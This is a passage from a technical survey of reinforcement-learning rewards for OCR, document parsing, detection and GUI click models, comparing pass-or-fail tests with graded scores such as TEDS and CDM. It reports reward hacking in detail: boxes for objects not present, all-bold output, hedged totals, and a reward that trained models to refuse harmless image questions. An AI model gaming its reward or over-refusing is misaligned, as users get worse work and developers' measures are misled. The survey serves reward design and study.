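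On olmOCR-bench, the score rose from 78.5 per cent for the previous version to 82.4, each with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Tables improved most, from 72.9 to 84.9 per cent. SFT on the new data scored 78.3 overall, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning and weight averaging, whose effects the paper does not separate. The benchmark uses the same kinds of test as the reward, so the gain may not extend to errors that those tests don't cover.

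Fourteen tests check only part of a page. If they involve ten of a table's 40 cells, an error in any of the other 30 goes unnoticed. But the model can't tell from the image which cells the program will test, so it has to get more cells right to pass more tests on average. Leaving out a whole kind of test is a bigger problem. If no test checks footnotes, for example, the reward does nothing to improve them.

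### More checks, and a mixed result

*LightOnOCR* applies a modified version of this recipe to LightOnOCR-2, a model with one billion parameters. The developers penalise repetition, which they detect by measuring how far the output can be compressed. They also reward formulas that KaTeX can render, and reject formatting faults such as unbalanced brackets or HTML tags inside mathematics. They reverse olmOCR 2's tests for headers and footers, so that the model earns credit for including them. The rendering check is weaker than olmOCR 2's formula test because it only checks that a formula typesets without an error, so `\frac{a}{6}` would pass even if the page showed a different formula.

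The developers also tried moving the original weights only 40 per cent of the way towards those produced by reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting model with the original and fully trained ones. A lower edit distance is better.

| Test | Before | After | 40% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-bench, overall (%) | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Scientific papers (%) | 84.9 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
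| Old scans of mathematics (%) | 80.3 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Other old scans (%) | 47.0 | 42.2 | 45.4 |
| OmniDocBench, English tables, TEDS | 82.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| OmniDocBench, English text, edit distance | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.071 |

Training improved mathematics and tables, and cut the share of outputs with repetition loops from 1.14 to 0.50 per cent. But it made the transcription of old scans and ordinary text worse. The scans may have suffered because the synthetic training pages are much cleaner than old paper. The higher edit distance on OmniDocBench may partly reflect formatting, to which the developers say the benchmark is sensitive. However, the same recipe had a larger effect on their previous model, raising its olmOCR-bench score from 76.1 to 77.7 and its edit distance on English text from 0.090 to 0.267. Measuring how much of that increase in edit distance came from formatting would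 be useful, because a model could pass more tests while getting more of the untested text wrong.

A separate version of LightOnOCR-2 also writes a box around each picture on the page. It numbers the pictures, and the program compares boxes that have the same number. The reward is

box reward = mean IoU of the shared numbers × (shared numbers / larger number of pictures)

where the last term is the number of pictures in the output or in the reference, whichever is larger. If a page has three pictures and the model finds two, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. Matching by number is simpler than Hungarian matching but more fragile. A model that misses the first picture and starts counting at the second would have every later box compared with the wrong picture.

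This version reached an F1 score of 0.78 on the manually reviewed part of the developers' benchmark, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. Chandra, a model nine times larger, scored 0.75. The paper does not report box scores from before reinforcement learning, so the reward's contribution is unknown. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the model's transcription score on olmOCR-bench, from 80.8 to 80.2, and lowered its score on ordinary old scans from 46.0 to 39.7.

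### Testing whether the output works

A transcription can be accurate almost everywhere and still be unusable, for instance when one unclosed brace stops a LaTeX document from compiling. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TEXOCR*, trained a two-billion-parameter model to turn pages of scientific papers into LaTeX that someone could compile and edit. After SFT on 404,000 pages, they used reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail versions of the nine metrics in their benchmark:

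- sentences, formulas and the numbers in tables
- section headings, citations and references to figures and tables
- overall edit similarity, obvious failures such as empty output, and whether the page compiles

A threshold turns any graded score, such as edit similarity, into a pass or a fail. The reward is again the share of tests passed.

The average benchmark score rose from 70.0 to 75.0. The largest gains were in references to figures and tables, from 74.1 to 86.8, and in citations, from 74.5 to 85.9. These references and citations take up very few characters on a page, so errors in them would barely change the edit distance, but a program can check them easily.

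The share of papers that compiled rose only from 44.3 to 45.2 per cent, below the base model's 57.4 per cent before any of this training. One likely reason for the small gain is that the reward checks each page on its own, whereas the benchmark joins all the pages of a paper, about seven on average, before compiling. If pages fail independently, a success rate of 45 per cent for papers means about 89 per cent for single pages. Most rollouts would then already pass the test, so the model could learn little from it. The base model's papers may compile more often because it attempts less, as it got only 1.5 per cent of its references to figures and tables right.

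The TexOCR team also removed each group of tests in turn, and concluded that each group mainly supports its own metrics. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. Removing the group that includes the compilation test raised the compilation rate slightly, to 46.3 per cent, and removing the tests of sentences, formulas and tables raised it to 48.9. The citation score fell by at least nine points whichever group was removed. Some of this may be noise, since the comparison does not report variation between runs, but the results suggest that the tests affect each other in ways that are hard to predict.

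Individual tests can also be too lenient. TexOCR's formula metric accepts an output if all the symbols of either the output or the reference appear in the same order within the other. An output of x = a + b can therefore pass when the reference is x = a + b + c, provided the two are similar enough for the program to pair them. The table metric compares the numbers in two tables, but its description mentions no check of their positions, so two swapped columns could go unnoticed.

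### Graded scores for tables and formulas

The alternative is to keep partial credit but measure something better than characters. For tables, the usual choice is TEDS, which applies edit distance to the structure of the table. In HTML, a table is a tree, with the table at the root, a branch for each row and a leaf for each cell. The program finds the cheapest way to turn one tree into the other by inserting, deleting and changing nodes, and then calculates

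TEDS = 1 − tree edit distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

In the standard version, inserting or deleting a node adds 1 to the tree edit distance. Changing the text in a cell adds the normalised edit distance between the two texts, which is at most 1. The following price list has ten nodes: the table, three rows and six cells.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Paper | 40.00 |
| Ink | 85.00 |

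If the model leaves out the last row, the program has to insert a row and two cells, so TEDS is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. If the model writes all six cells in one row, the program has to remove that row and insert three new ones above the cells, so TEDS is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. The next table compares these scores with the edit similarity of the HTML text.

| Error | TEDS | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 85.00 read as 35.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
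| Last row missing | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All six cells in one row | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| No table at all | 0 | 0 |

TEDS penalizes the broken layout much more heavily, and that layout would make the table useless to most readers. But it still gives a score of 0.98 to a table with the wrong price for ink.

DocPO, Tencent's document-parsing method, sets a penalty of 2 for inserting or deleting a node or changing how many rows or columns a cell spans, and a penalty of 1 for changing only the content. Under these penalties, the missing row lowers the score to 0.40. If even a one-digit change gets the full penalty of 1, the wrong price lowers it to 0.90. Wang and colleagues compared this reward with plain edit distance on the same starting model. The table score rose from 90.05 to 91.70 on OmniDocBench and from 86.01 to 87.21 on their harder test set. Some improvement was likely, since the benchmark also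 measures tables by TEDS, but the comparison suggests that the choice of reward matters.

For formulas, the graded score is CDM, or character detection matching. A program renders the model's formula and the reference as images and checks which characters match. If the reference is `\frac{a}{b}`, then `{a \over b}` gets full marks because it renders to the same image. With `\frac{a}{6}`, the a and the fraction bar match but the 6 does not, so the score is about 0.67 if the bar counts as a character.

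In DocPO's formula reward, the language-model judge's verdict of 1 or 0 counts for 80 per cent and edit similarity for the rest, provided the formula compiles. The different scores for the fraction, with the reference `\frac{a}{b}` and a correct judge, are:

| Output | Edit similarity | Rendering test | CDM | DocPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{a \over b}` | 0.18 | pass | 1 | 0.84 |
| `\frac{a}{6}` | 0.91 | fail | 0.67 | 0.18 |

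All three alternatives ranked the correct fraction first. The judge, a general language model with seven billion parameters, agreed with human annotators on 97.5 per cent of 200 formula pairs. On OmniDocBench, DocPO's mixture scored 93.93, against 93.01 with the judge alone and 92.86 with edit similarity alone. Removing the compilation check lowered the score to 92.93. Weighting the judge and edit similarity equally scored 92.76, slightly below either alone, so differences this small probably include a fair amount of noise.

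### A different score for each part of the page

The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* from Alibaba describes a reward that uses the same three scores as TeleOCR: edit similarity, CDM and TEDS. The reward is the average of the scores for the types of content that appear in the reference. If a page has text and a table but no formulas, edit similarity and TEDS each count for half.

OvisOCR2's reward gives small elements a lot of weight. A table with 200 of a page's 2,000 characters counts for half of the reward, but only a tenth under Xiaomi-OCR-0, which weights elements by their share of characters. OvisOCR2's approach would suit a reader who needs the table, but on a page with one short formula, a single misread symbol could outweigh dozens of errors in the text. The average also includes formulas and tables only when they appear in the reference, so an invented table on a page of plain text would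 not lower the table score.

Scoring structure takes more computing time than comparing strings, especially when the program has to render formulas. OvisOCR2 gives full marks to formulas that match the reference exactly after normalisation and 0 to missing or invalid ones. It runs CDM only on the rest, with a time limit for each. Tables that match exactly also get full marks without going through TEDS. If the output hits the length limit or the program cannot parse its structure, OvisOCR2 sets the affected scores to 0.

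The developers could not apply this reward directly to their final model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. In an early trial, the small model drifted further from its starting point than a larger one did, and its tables got worse. So they trained a model with four billion parameters and used it as a teacher. The small model wrote its own transcriptions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench v1.6, the highest in the developers' comparison. The final model also benefited from new data and from averaging several versions, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

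*HunyuanOCR-1.5* divides the page into plain text and special elements (tables and charts). Its reward is a weighted sum of the text's edit similarity and the elements' average score. Half of a table's score comes from its content and half from its structure. The developers rejected standard TEDS because it compares cell contents by characters, which causes the same `{a \over b}` problem whenever a cell contains a formula. They remove purely stylistic differences before comparing the contents.

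They also object to TEDS-S, the version that scores only the structure, because they think it is too opaque for the model to learn which part of the table was wrong. This argument is weaker because, in ordinary GRPO, the model receives one number for the whole rollout, whichever formula produced it. A more transparent score helps developers find faults in the reward, but it would help the model only if it ranked the rollouts better or if the developers assigned credit to separate parts of the table.

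### Sharpening the score during training

DocPO's other idea is to change the shape of a graded reward as the model improves. Its developers call this step-aware annealing. They raise the score to a power that grows with the training step s:

reward = score^γ, where γ = 1 + 8 × (1 − e^(−s/τ))

At the start γ is 1, so the reward is just the score. The constant τ sets the pace and is about half the length of training, so γ approaches 8 by the end. The power also grows faster when recent rewards for that type of content vary a lot. The order of the rollouts never changes, but the gaps between them do. Here are the advantages for four rollouts:

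| Score | Advantage with γ = 1 | Advantage with γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.70 | +0.94 |
| 0.97 | +0.58 | +0.54 |
| 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.19 |
| 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.67 |

With the plain score, one bad rollout makes the three good ones look almost alike. Raising the score to the eighth power separates them, so training favours the best one more clearly.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit differently, saying that nearly correct outputs have similar scores and therefore small advantages, but GRPO already corrects for that by dividing by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97 give advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 with the plain score, and +1.44, −0.03, −0.03 and −1.39 with the eighth power. Using the eighth power therefore changes almost nothing when all the rollouts are good. It mainly helps when good and bad rollouts appear together, which is more common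 on hard pages.

The results fit this explanation, since the formula and table scores rose most on the harder test set. For text, lower is better.

| Content and test set | Plain reward | With annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Text, OmniDocBench | 0.0238 | 0.0125 |
| Text, harder set | 0.0330 | 0.0220 |
| Formulas, OmniDocBench | 93.93 | 94.70 |
| Formulas, harder set | 87.69 | 92.88 |
| Tables, OmniDocBench | 91.70 | 93.01 |
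| Tables, harder set | 87.21 | 90.60 |

The developers also tried simpler versions on OmniDocBench tables. Fixed powers of 2, 4 and 8 scored 92.1, 91.9 and 92.3, so even a constant power helped a little. Annealing without the adjustment for varying rewards scored 92.73, and the full method scored 93.01.

A separate experiment with 80,000 training samples compared annealing with other ways of reshaping the reward. Replacing each score with its rank in the group gave the worst overall result, 88.32. Ranks discard the size of the differences, so a trivial slip can lower the reward as much as a missing table. Giving no credit below 0.8 and stretching the range above it scored 90.53, a smooth S-shaped curve scored 91.05, and annealing scored 92.18.

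### Choosing between tests and graded scores

The main weakness of a single test is that it gives every failure the same reward. Suppose four rollouts transcribe a table with TEDS scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0, the last because the table is missing. If the pass mark is 0.9, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training discourages the nearly correct table as strongly as the missing one. With TEDS itself as the reward, the advantages are +0.95, +0.68, 0 and −1.63, which guide a model that is still learning to write tables much better.

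Using many small tests reduces this problem. In olmOCR 2, a table with one misplaced value fails only the tests that involve that value, while a missing table fails all of its tests, so the share of tests passed is also a graded score. Unlike with TEDS or edit distance, the developers choose which facts count. They can test the total on an invoice and ignore the position of a caption. TEDS and edit distance weigh errors by the number of characters or nodes they affect, which is why TEDS gives 0.98 to the price list with the wrong price.

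Tests also ignore trivial differences. If two rollouts differ only in a detail that no test covers, they get the same reward, and GRPO can't turn the detail into a large advantage. But tests also miss serious errors they don't cover, as may have happened with LightOnOCR-2's old scans. For ordinary running text, where nearly every character matters and correct transcriptions look alike, edit similarity covers more with less effort. Tests seem better suited to captions, cross-references and important values in tables, where partial credit makes little sense.

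None of these papers trains the same model on the same pages with both kinds of reward. Poznanski and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The nearest thing is a comparison in which Wang and colleagues gave finished models the same cropped pieces of pages:

| Model | Reward | OmniDocBench | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser | edit similarity, paragraph count and order | 89.13 | 87.50 |
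| olmOCR 2 | pass-or-fail tests | 93.05 | 89.12 |
| DocPO | graded scores with annealing | 95.49 | 93.76 |

Wang and colleagues attribute DocPO's lead to its graded rewards and annealing. But DocPO's reinforcement learning also used 612,000 cropped pieces like those in the test, while olmOCR 2's used 2,186 full pages. On full pages, however, an updated Infinity-Parser scored 82.5 on olmOCR-bench by its developers' own measurement, practically the same as olmOCR 2's 82.4, even though olmOCR 2 had trained on the kinds of test that benchmark uses.

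TexOCR would suit a fair comparison of pass/fail and graded rewards. Several of its tests compute a graded score and then apply a pass mark, so its developers could retrain on the same pages without the pass marks and see which model does better.

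## How models raise the score without doing the task

With both pass-or-fail tests and graded scores, GRPO makes higher-scoring outputs more likely whether or not they are better, so a small mismatch between the score and the task can have a larger effect as training continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

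A model can raise its score without doing the task better for three reasons:

- The scoring program has a gap, so some errors cost nothing.
- The metric counts only one kind of error, such as missing objects but not invented ones.
- The metric works well on ordinary outputs, but training pushes the model beyond the range in which it tracks quality.

Developers can often fix a gap in a metric with one line of code, and they can fix a one-sided metric by also measuring the side it leaves out. A metric that fails only under heavy optimisation is harder to deal with, because it may pass every check before training.

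### Boxes for objects that are not there

Shen and colleagues found a gap in the scoring program when they trained a three-billion-parameter model to detect objects. Each prompt listed descriptions of objects to find, including one to three taken from other images, so the model also had to learn what to leave out. The reward was mAP, computed with the official COCO evaluation code.

That code averages the average precision scores of all categories, but skips any category with no objects because average precision is undefined there. This does little harm on a whole test set. Nearly every category appears in some image, so a box drawn for a cat that isn't there lowers the score for cats. But a reward has to score one image at a time, so the code skips every category absent from that image, and any boxes the model drew for those categories don't lower the score.

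Suppose a photograph shows one dog, and the prompt asks for a dog, a cat and a bicycle. A perfect box around the dog scores 1, and the model still scores 1 if it adds boxes for a cat and a bicycle. Because the model is never certain what is in the image, adding them raises its average reward. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a cat, a cat box doesn't change the reward when there is no cat, and a correct one raises it from 0.5 to 1 when the image shows both a dog and a cat. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by naming every category.

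The model also wrote many duplicate boxes and still got fairly high rewards, probably because of how mAP treats precision. For each level of recall, the code takes the highest precision the model reaches at that level or any higher one. On a single image, duplicates that come after the correct box therefore don't lower the score.

Shen and colleagues fixed the reward by multiplying mAP by a factor:

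min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

Listing all three categories in the dog photograph now scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. If the model has found the dog and adds a box for a cat, the reward falls from 1 to 0.5 when there is no cat and rises from 0.5 to 1 when there is one. With this factor, the extra box therefore raises the expected reward only if a cat is more likely than not to be there.

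They tested the models on a subset of COCO, asking for all 80 categories in every image, and on OVDEval, a detection benchmark that includes misleading descriptions. Higher is better throughout:

| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.15 | 39.4 | 26.50 |
| GRPO, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
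| GRPO, mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| GRPO, mAP with the factor | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Using mAP as the training reward lowered the model's mAP, because the reward program scored images one by one and mAP has a loophole only when it is scored that way. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell by ten points.

Longer outputs were an early warning sign. When the reward was based on mAP at a single threshold, outputs grew much longer during training, especially without a KL penalty. The penalty limited the growth but did not change which outputs scored highest. With the factor, outputs stayed short in the main detection runs, even though those runs had no KL penalty.

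With the corrected reward, the model began to work out which objects were present before drawing any boxes, which Shen and colleagues describe as an "aha moment." A simpler explanation is that the old reward gave no credit for deciding that an object was absent, so training did not reinforce checking for it.

Shen and colleagues also report that, as a side effect, training improved precision more than recall, because the factor penalises surplus boxes. Precision rose by 19.7 points and recall by 7.8 for the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 16.8 and 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. They warn that the penalty can reduce recall slightly, though recall rose at all three model sizes.

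The paper gives the smallest model's precision after training as 57.57 per cent in the text but 67.34 in the tables. The lower figure would mean that precision rose by only 1.5 points while recall rose by ten, the opposite of the pattern in the larger models. Four tables use 67.34, so the figure in the text is probably wrong.

### Text that only has to appear

A scoring program can work as intended and still fail to penalize extra output. The recall-only box reward in the TreeBench experiment had this flaw, and the model listed so many boxes that it never reached an answer. Text rewards have the same problem when they check only that something appears on the page.

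Rangapur and colleagues found a flaw in tests of bold, italics and other formatting. The tests check whether the marks in the reference appear in the output, but not whether the output adds marks that the reference lacks. Suppose four of a page's 40 lines are bold. A model that makes every line bold passes all four tests, as does one that gets the page exactly right. If three rollouts each find three of the bold lines and a fourth makes everything bold, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

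Rangapur and colleagues subtract a penalty when the output has more styling than the page. Plain text always avoids this penalty. In one run, they rescaled the reward terms, which gave penalties as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The model then removed its formatting to avoid the penalty. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it.

Tests that only check whether the right answer is present also reward hedging. If the model cannot tell whether the invoice total is 1,250.00 or 1,280.00, it can write both and pass. Edit similarity discourages this. Against the reference "Total due: 1,250.00", the line with both numbers scores 0.68, while a single guess scores 1 if it is right and 0.95 if it is wrong.

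A more common problem is repetition loops, in which a model repeats a passage until it reaches the length limit. Writing a page twice halves its edit similarity, but the output still passes the same presence tests because every original phrase is still there. This is why olmOCR 2 rewards outputs that end properly and LightOnOCR penalises loops directly. LightOnOCR-2 already had loops before reinforcement learning, so rewards based on presence tests don't necessarily cause them, but a reward that ignores repetition does nothing to remove them.

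### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

Some software agents that operate a computer from screenshots choose where to click by drawing a box around the target button and clicking the box's centre. Developers can reward the model when the centre lands on the target, or they can reward the box's IoU with the target. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *GUI-G1* that these two rewards push the size of the box in opposite directions.

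One study trained a three-billion-parameter model on 900 examples from phones, websites and desktop programs, with eight rollouts per example and no KL penalty. Rewarding hits made the model hit the target more often, but its boxes shrank and their intersection over union (IoU) with the target dropped later in training. Rewarding IoU made the boxes grow and overlap the targets better, but the model hit the target less often.

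A small example shows how the two scores can come apart. Suppose a button runs from 100 to 140 pixels across, and the model draws one of two boxes with the right height:

| Box | IoU | Centre | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.40 | 150, outside the button | 0 |
| 100 to 116 | 0.40 | 108, inside the button | 1 |

IoU gives these boxes the same score, while the hit reward favours the small one. IoU also penalises a box less for being too large than for being too small by the same margin. For a 40-pixel square, a box that is 10 pixels too small on every side has an IoU of 0.25, while one that is 10 pixels too large on every side has an IoU of 0.44. A perfect box still gets the highest score, but among imperfect rollouts GRPO will tend to favour the larger boxes.

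Zhou and colleagues combined the two rewards and added a term that compares each edge with the reference:

reward = hit + 0.25 × IoU + 0.125 × edge term

Adding the edge term improved both hits and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the right size. Used by itself, the term failed completely, and the model did not even write its answers in the right format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it gives too much credit to poor boxes. The term measures errors relative to the whole screen, so on a screen 1,000 pixels square, a box with every edge 100 pixels out of place scores 0.9.

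They describe both changes in size as reward hacking, but shrinking matters less if the agent only clicks the centre, because a small box on the right button then works as well as an exact one. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping a simple hit reward for a model that outputs click points, because more detailed rewards gave similar results. *GUI-C²* (2026) scores the click and the box separately, because its system also uses the box when deciding whether to refine the answer.

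The late fall in IoU is also the closest example in these experiments of optimizing a sound metric too far. While a model still confuses one button with another, hitting the target more often probably means drawing better boxes. Once most rollouts hit the target, the reward no longer depends on box quality, and box size can drift. The clearest evidence for this kind of failure is still Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on learned reward models, where scores kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Optimizing IoU probably has a similar limit once the edges of a model's boxes are within the annotators' margin of error.

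But a flawed reward does not always do damage. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compares the usual reward, for clicking inside a labelled box, with a reward for what the click does. The box reward gives no credit to clicks outside the box that have the right effect. The researchers trained on 1,745 tasks from Gitea, a web application for hosting program code, and tested on 1,841 tasks with unfamiliar page layouts and on three other test sets. They ran each method three times with different random seeds. They concluded that the errors in the box reward acted as noise and averaged out. Some differences of about 1.4 points between single runs reversed with another seed, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between rewards in other papers too.

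The COCO scorer gave the model unearned credit for naming more categories in every image, so training could consistently reinforce that behaviour. By contrast, failing to credit some good clicks apparently didn't favour any particular wrong behaviour.

### Faults left over from imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause duplicate and oversized boxes that look like the result of reward hacking. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* attributes both faults in its model, Rex-Omni, to SFT. During SFT, the model continues a correct list of boxes whose length the reference has fixed, so it never has to determine when to stop. At inference, it sometimes repeats a box or draws one large box around a whole crowd of objects.

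The developers then used GRPO with an F1 score that gives partial credit for IoU and penalises both faults. If 50 small objects each fill 1 per cent of an image, one box around the whole image scores only about 0.02.

To measure the effect of the duplicates, the developers removed them from both models' outputs and recalculated F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They counted only severe cases, in which the same coordinates appeared at least ten times in a row and the output had more than twice the true number of boxes.

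| Test set | SFT | SFT without duplicates | GRPO | GRPO without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| LVIS | 60.3 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| VisDrone | 55.6 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

On VisDrone, a set of crowded aerial photographs, removing duplicates from the SFT model's output raised the score as much as reinforcement learning did. On COCO and LVIS, GRPO kept most of its lead over the SFT model after duplicates were removed. The paper's text gives the VisDrone improvement as 15.3 per cent, but according to the table, that is the share of predictions removed, and the score rose by 6.7 points.

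Oversized boxes made a larger difference on Dense200, another set of crowded images. The SFT model gave a single box covering more than 95 per cent of the image in 20.5 per cent of its predictions, compared with 3.5 per cent for the GRPO model. Leaving out these cases cut GRPO's lead in average F1 from 13.4 points to 3.3. This somewhat favours the SFT model, since it drops the images on which that model failed most badly.

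When both models had found the right number of objects and matched them all, GRPO raised the average F1 on COCO only from 63.0 to 63.5. In this experiment, the overlap reward mainly reduced wrong object counts and unmatched objects, and did little to make the boxes more accurate.

This reward also has a loophole, because its formula lets several reference boxes match the same prediction. Suppose two mugs of equal height span pixels 0 to 100 and 40 to 140 horizontally. One box around both has an IoU of 0.71 with each mug's reference box, and the formula gives it an F1 of 0.95. Two separate boxes, each with an IoU of 0.9, together score only 0.90. The drop in oversized boxes suggests this rarely affected training, probably because few objects overlap so much. One-to-one matching would close the loophole.

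### Measuring how often training rewards a failure

A high rate of bad outputs after training does not show that the reward caused them, as Rex-Omni's duplicates illustrate. Yao, Wang and colleagues tried to separate old faults from new ones in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by comparing each trained model with its SFT version. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

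The outcome-only reward depended on whether the question was risky and whether the reply contained phrases such as "I cannot". The answer-aware reward also measured how many words of a reference answer the reply contained. The evidence-aware reward added credit for mentioning things from a list of what the image showed, and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. None of these rewards used IoU or edit distance.

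A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the replies. It labelled a reply as hacking if, for example, the reply refused a harmless question or ignored the image. The hacking rate is the share of all replies with this label. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among only the replies that earned a higher training reward than the SFT model's reply. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are hacking, which makes the hacking rate 30 per cent. If the reward rose on 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 are hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50 per cent. The gains in reward in this example fall disproportionately on failures.

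These are the hacking rates on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky:

| Model size | Outcome-only (%) | Answer-aware (%) | Evidence-aware, by keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The outcome-only reward strongly encouraged refusals. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 and answering earned −3. On a harmless one, refusing earned −1.5 and answering earned 1.5. Refusing therefore earned more on average whenever the chance that a question was risky exceeded one in three. About 36 per cent of the training questions were risky, so a model that ignored the image and refused everything would earn more than one that answered everything. All the runs had a KL penalty (β = 0.04), but it did not prevent the problem.

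Adding questions with unclear risk raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent. The increase is unsurprising because the reward was 2 for refusing such a question and only 0.5 for answering it.

In several settings, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate, including for the smallest and largest models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. This shows that the reward favoured failures. It does not quite prove Yao and colleagues' conclusion that training actively created them, because the measure does not account for whether the SFT model's reply to the same question was already a failure. Direct comparisons give better evidence that training did harm. After outcome-only training, the judge scored the smallest model's replies about one point lower out of ten, on average.

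Larger models hacked less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. When the largest model was trained on outcome alone, the judge still rated 54.9 per cent of its replies worse than the SFT version's. With the answer-aware reward, its average quality improved slightly, although the judge rated 26.4 per cent of its replies worse.

Checking visual evidence by keywords raised the hacking rate slightly at every model size. At 2 billion parameters, the increase was about seven replies out of 320. A reply could earn credit by naming objects without using them in its answer. The keyword lists had 19 items on average, and because the formula took the square root of the share named, naming one of 19 earned 23 per cent of the maximum.

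Yao and colleagues also checked the evidence with a model that looked at the image. Adding this check to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They attribute the different result to the more reliable check. But they tested this check on questions about charts, not on the safety questions, and the model that checked the evidence in training was also the judge in the evaluation. Training with a judge should raise the scores that judge gives, so this part of the study needs an independent test.

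A separate experiment compared training algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward that gave 5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other replies. GRPO had hacking rates of 48 to 53 per cent across the three model sizes tested. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation, had rates of 67 to 68 per cent. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion.

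GRPO may appear to resist hacking largely because it learns more slowly. If one of eight rollouts finds the sentence, that rollout's advantage is +2.6 under GRPO and +6 under RLOO. The negative advantages grow in the same proportion, so RLOO takes a larger step in the same direction. GRPO was the slowest of the three to reach a high reward. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether any of them resists hacking.

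The hacking rates do not carry over to boxes and transcriptions. A refusal contains no box and has very low edit similarity, so it would earn little reward. The result for format rewards is more relevant, because many box and document rewards include a format term. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Their keyword rewards also resemble text tests that check only for presence, since both give credit for the right words however the words are used.

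Developers can also measure the newly rewarded failure rate for boxes and pages. They can take the images on which the reward rose most after reinforcement learning, compare the outputs from before and after, and count how many actually improved. In Shen and colleagues' detection experiment, even a small sample would have included boxes around objects that were not there.

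## Testing a reward before training and combining its terms

Comparing outputs after a run shows which failures the reward encouraged, but only after the developers have paid for it. They can find many of the same faults before training because the reward is a program that will score any answer, including one written to break it. They write bad answers on purpose, score them, and change the reward until none of them beats an honest partial answer. Absolute scores matter little here because GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, so an empty page can safely score 0.3 as long as half a page scores more.

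Where possible, the honest answer should differ from the bad one in a single respect. A complete page with every line in bold is more useful than half a page, so the fair comparison is a complete page with some of its bold missing. These made-up examples show how simple draft terms can fail:

| Draft term | Bad answer | Honest answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDS, or 0.5 if there is no table to compare | table left out: 0.50 | poor table: 0.40 | score a missing table 0 |
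| Share of paragraph pairs not in the wrong order | empty page: 1 | ten paragraphs, two neighbours swapped: 0.98 | multiply by the share of the text present |
| Share of tested phrases present | whole page written twice: 1 | one phrase in ten misread: 0.90 | reduce credit for long outputs |
| Share of tested phrases present | paragraphs shuffled: 1 | one phrase in ten misread: 0.90 | add a term for order |
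| Share of bold lines marked bold | every line bold: 1 | three of four marked: 0.75 | subtract for surplus bold |
| Agreement in the number of boxes | three boxes on bare desk: 1 | one of three mugs boxed: 0.33 | count only boxes that overlap a mug |

Every fix to the reward needs new tests, since it can introduce another flaw. For example, if the penalty for unnecessary bold is too large, plain text will score higher than an attempt at formatting that bolds one wrong line.

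Shen and colleagues' first detection reward would have failed such a test. An answer with a box for every category in the prompt scored as high as a perfect one until they added a factor that penalized surplus boxes. But this method only finds faults that somebody thinks to look for, so it helps to check real rollouts from the starting model too, especially those that score well but read badly.

### Three rules from OCRia-1

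Rangapur and colleagues gave OCRia-1 a reward with 34 terms, an unusually large number. Twenty-two are scores, which give credit for what is right. The other twelve are penalties, which stay at zero unless the output has a particular error. The developers tested every term on constructed answers before training. They don't list those answers, but they describe three rules that came out of the tests.

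A term with nothing to compare must return zero. In one case, the program awarded a fixed, middling value by default, and a blank output could then collect 25 per cent of the combined score. A fixed score is harmless if every rollout for a page gets it, but not if a rollout can get it by leaving out what would be compared, such as a difficult table. Tests that check for absence have a similar weakness. *LightOnOCR* points out that an empty output can get a perfect score on olmOCR-bench's header and footer category, which rewards leaving text out.

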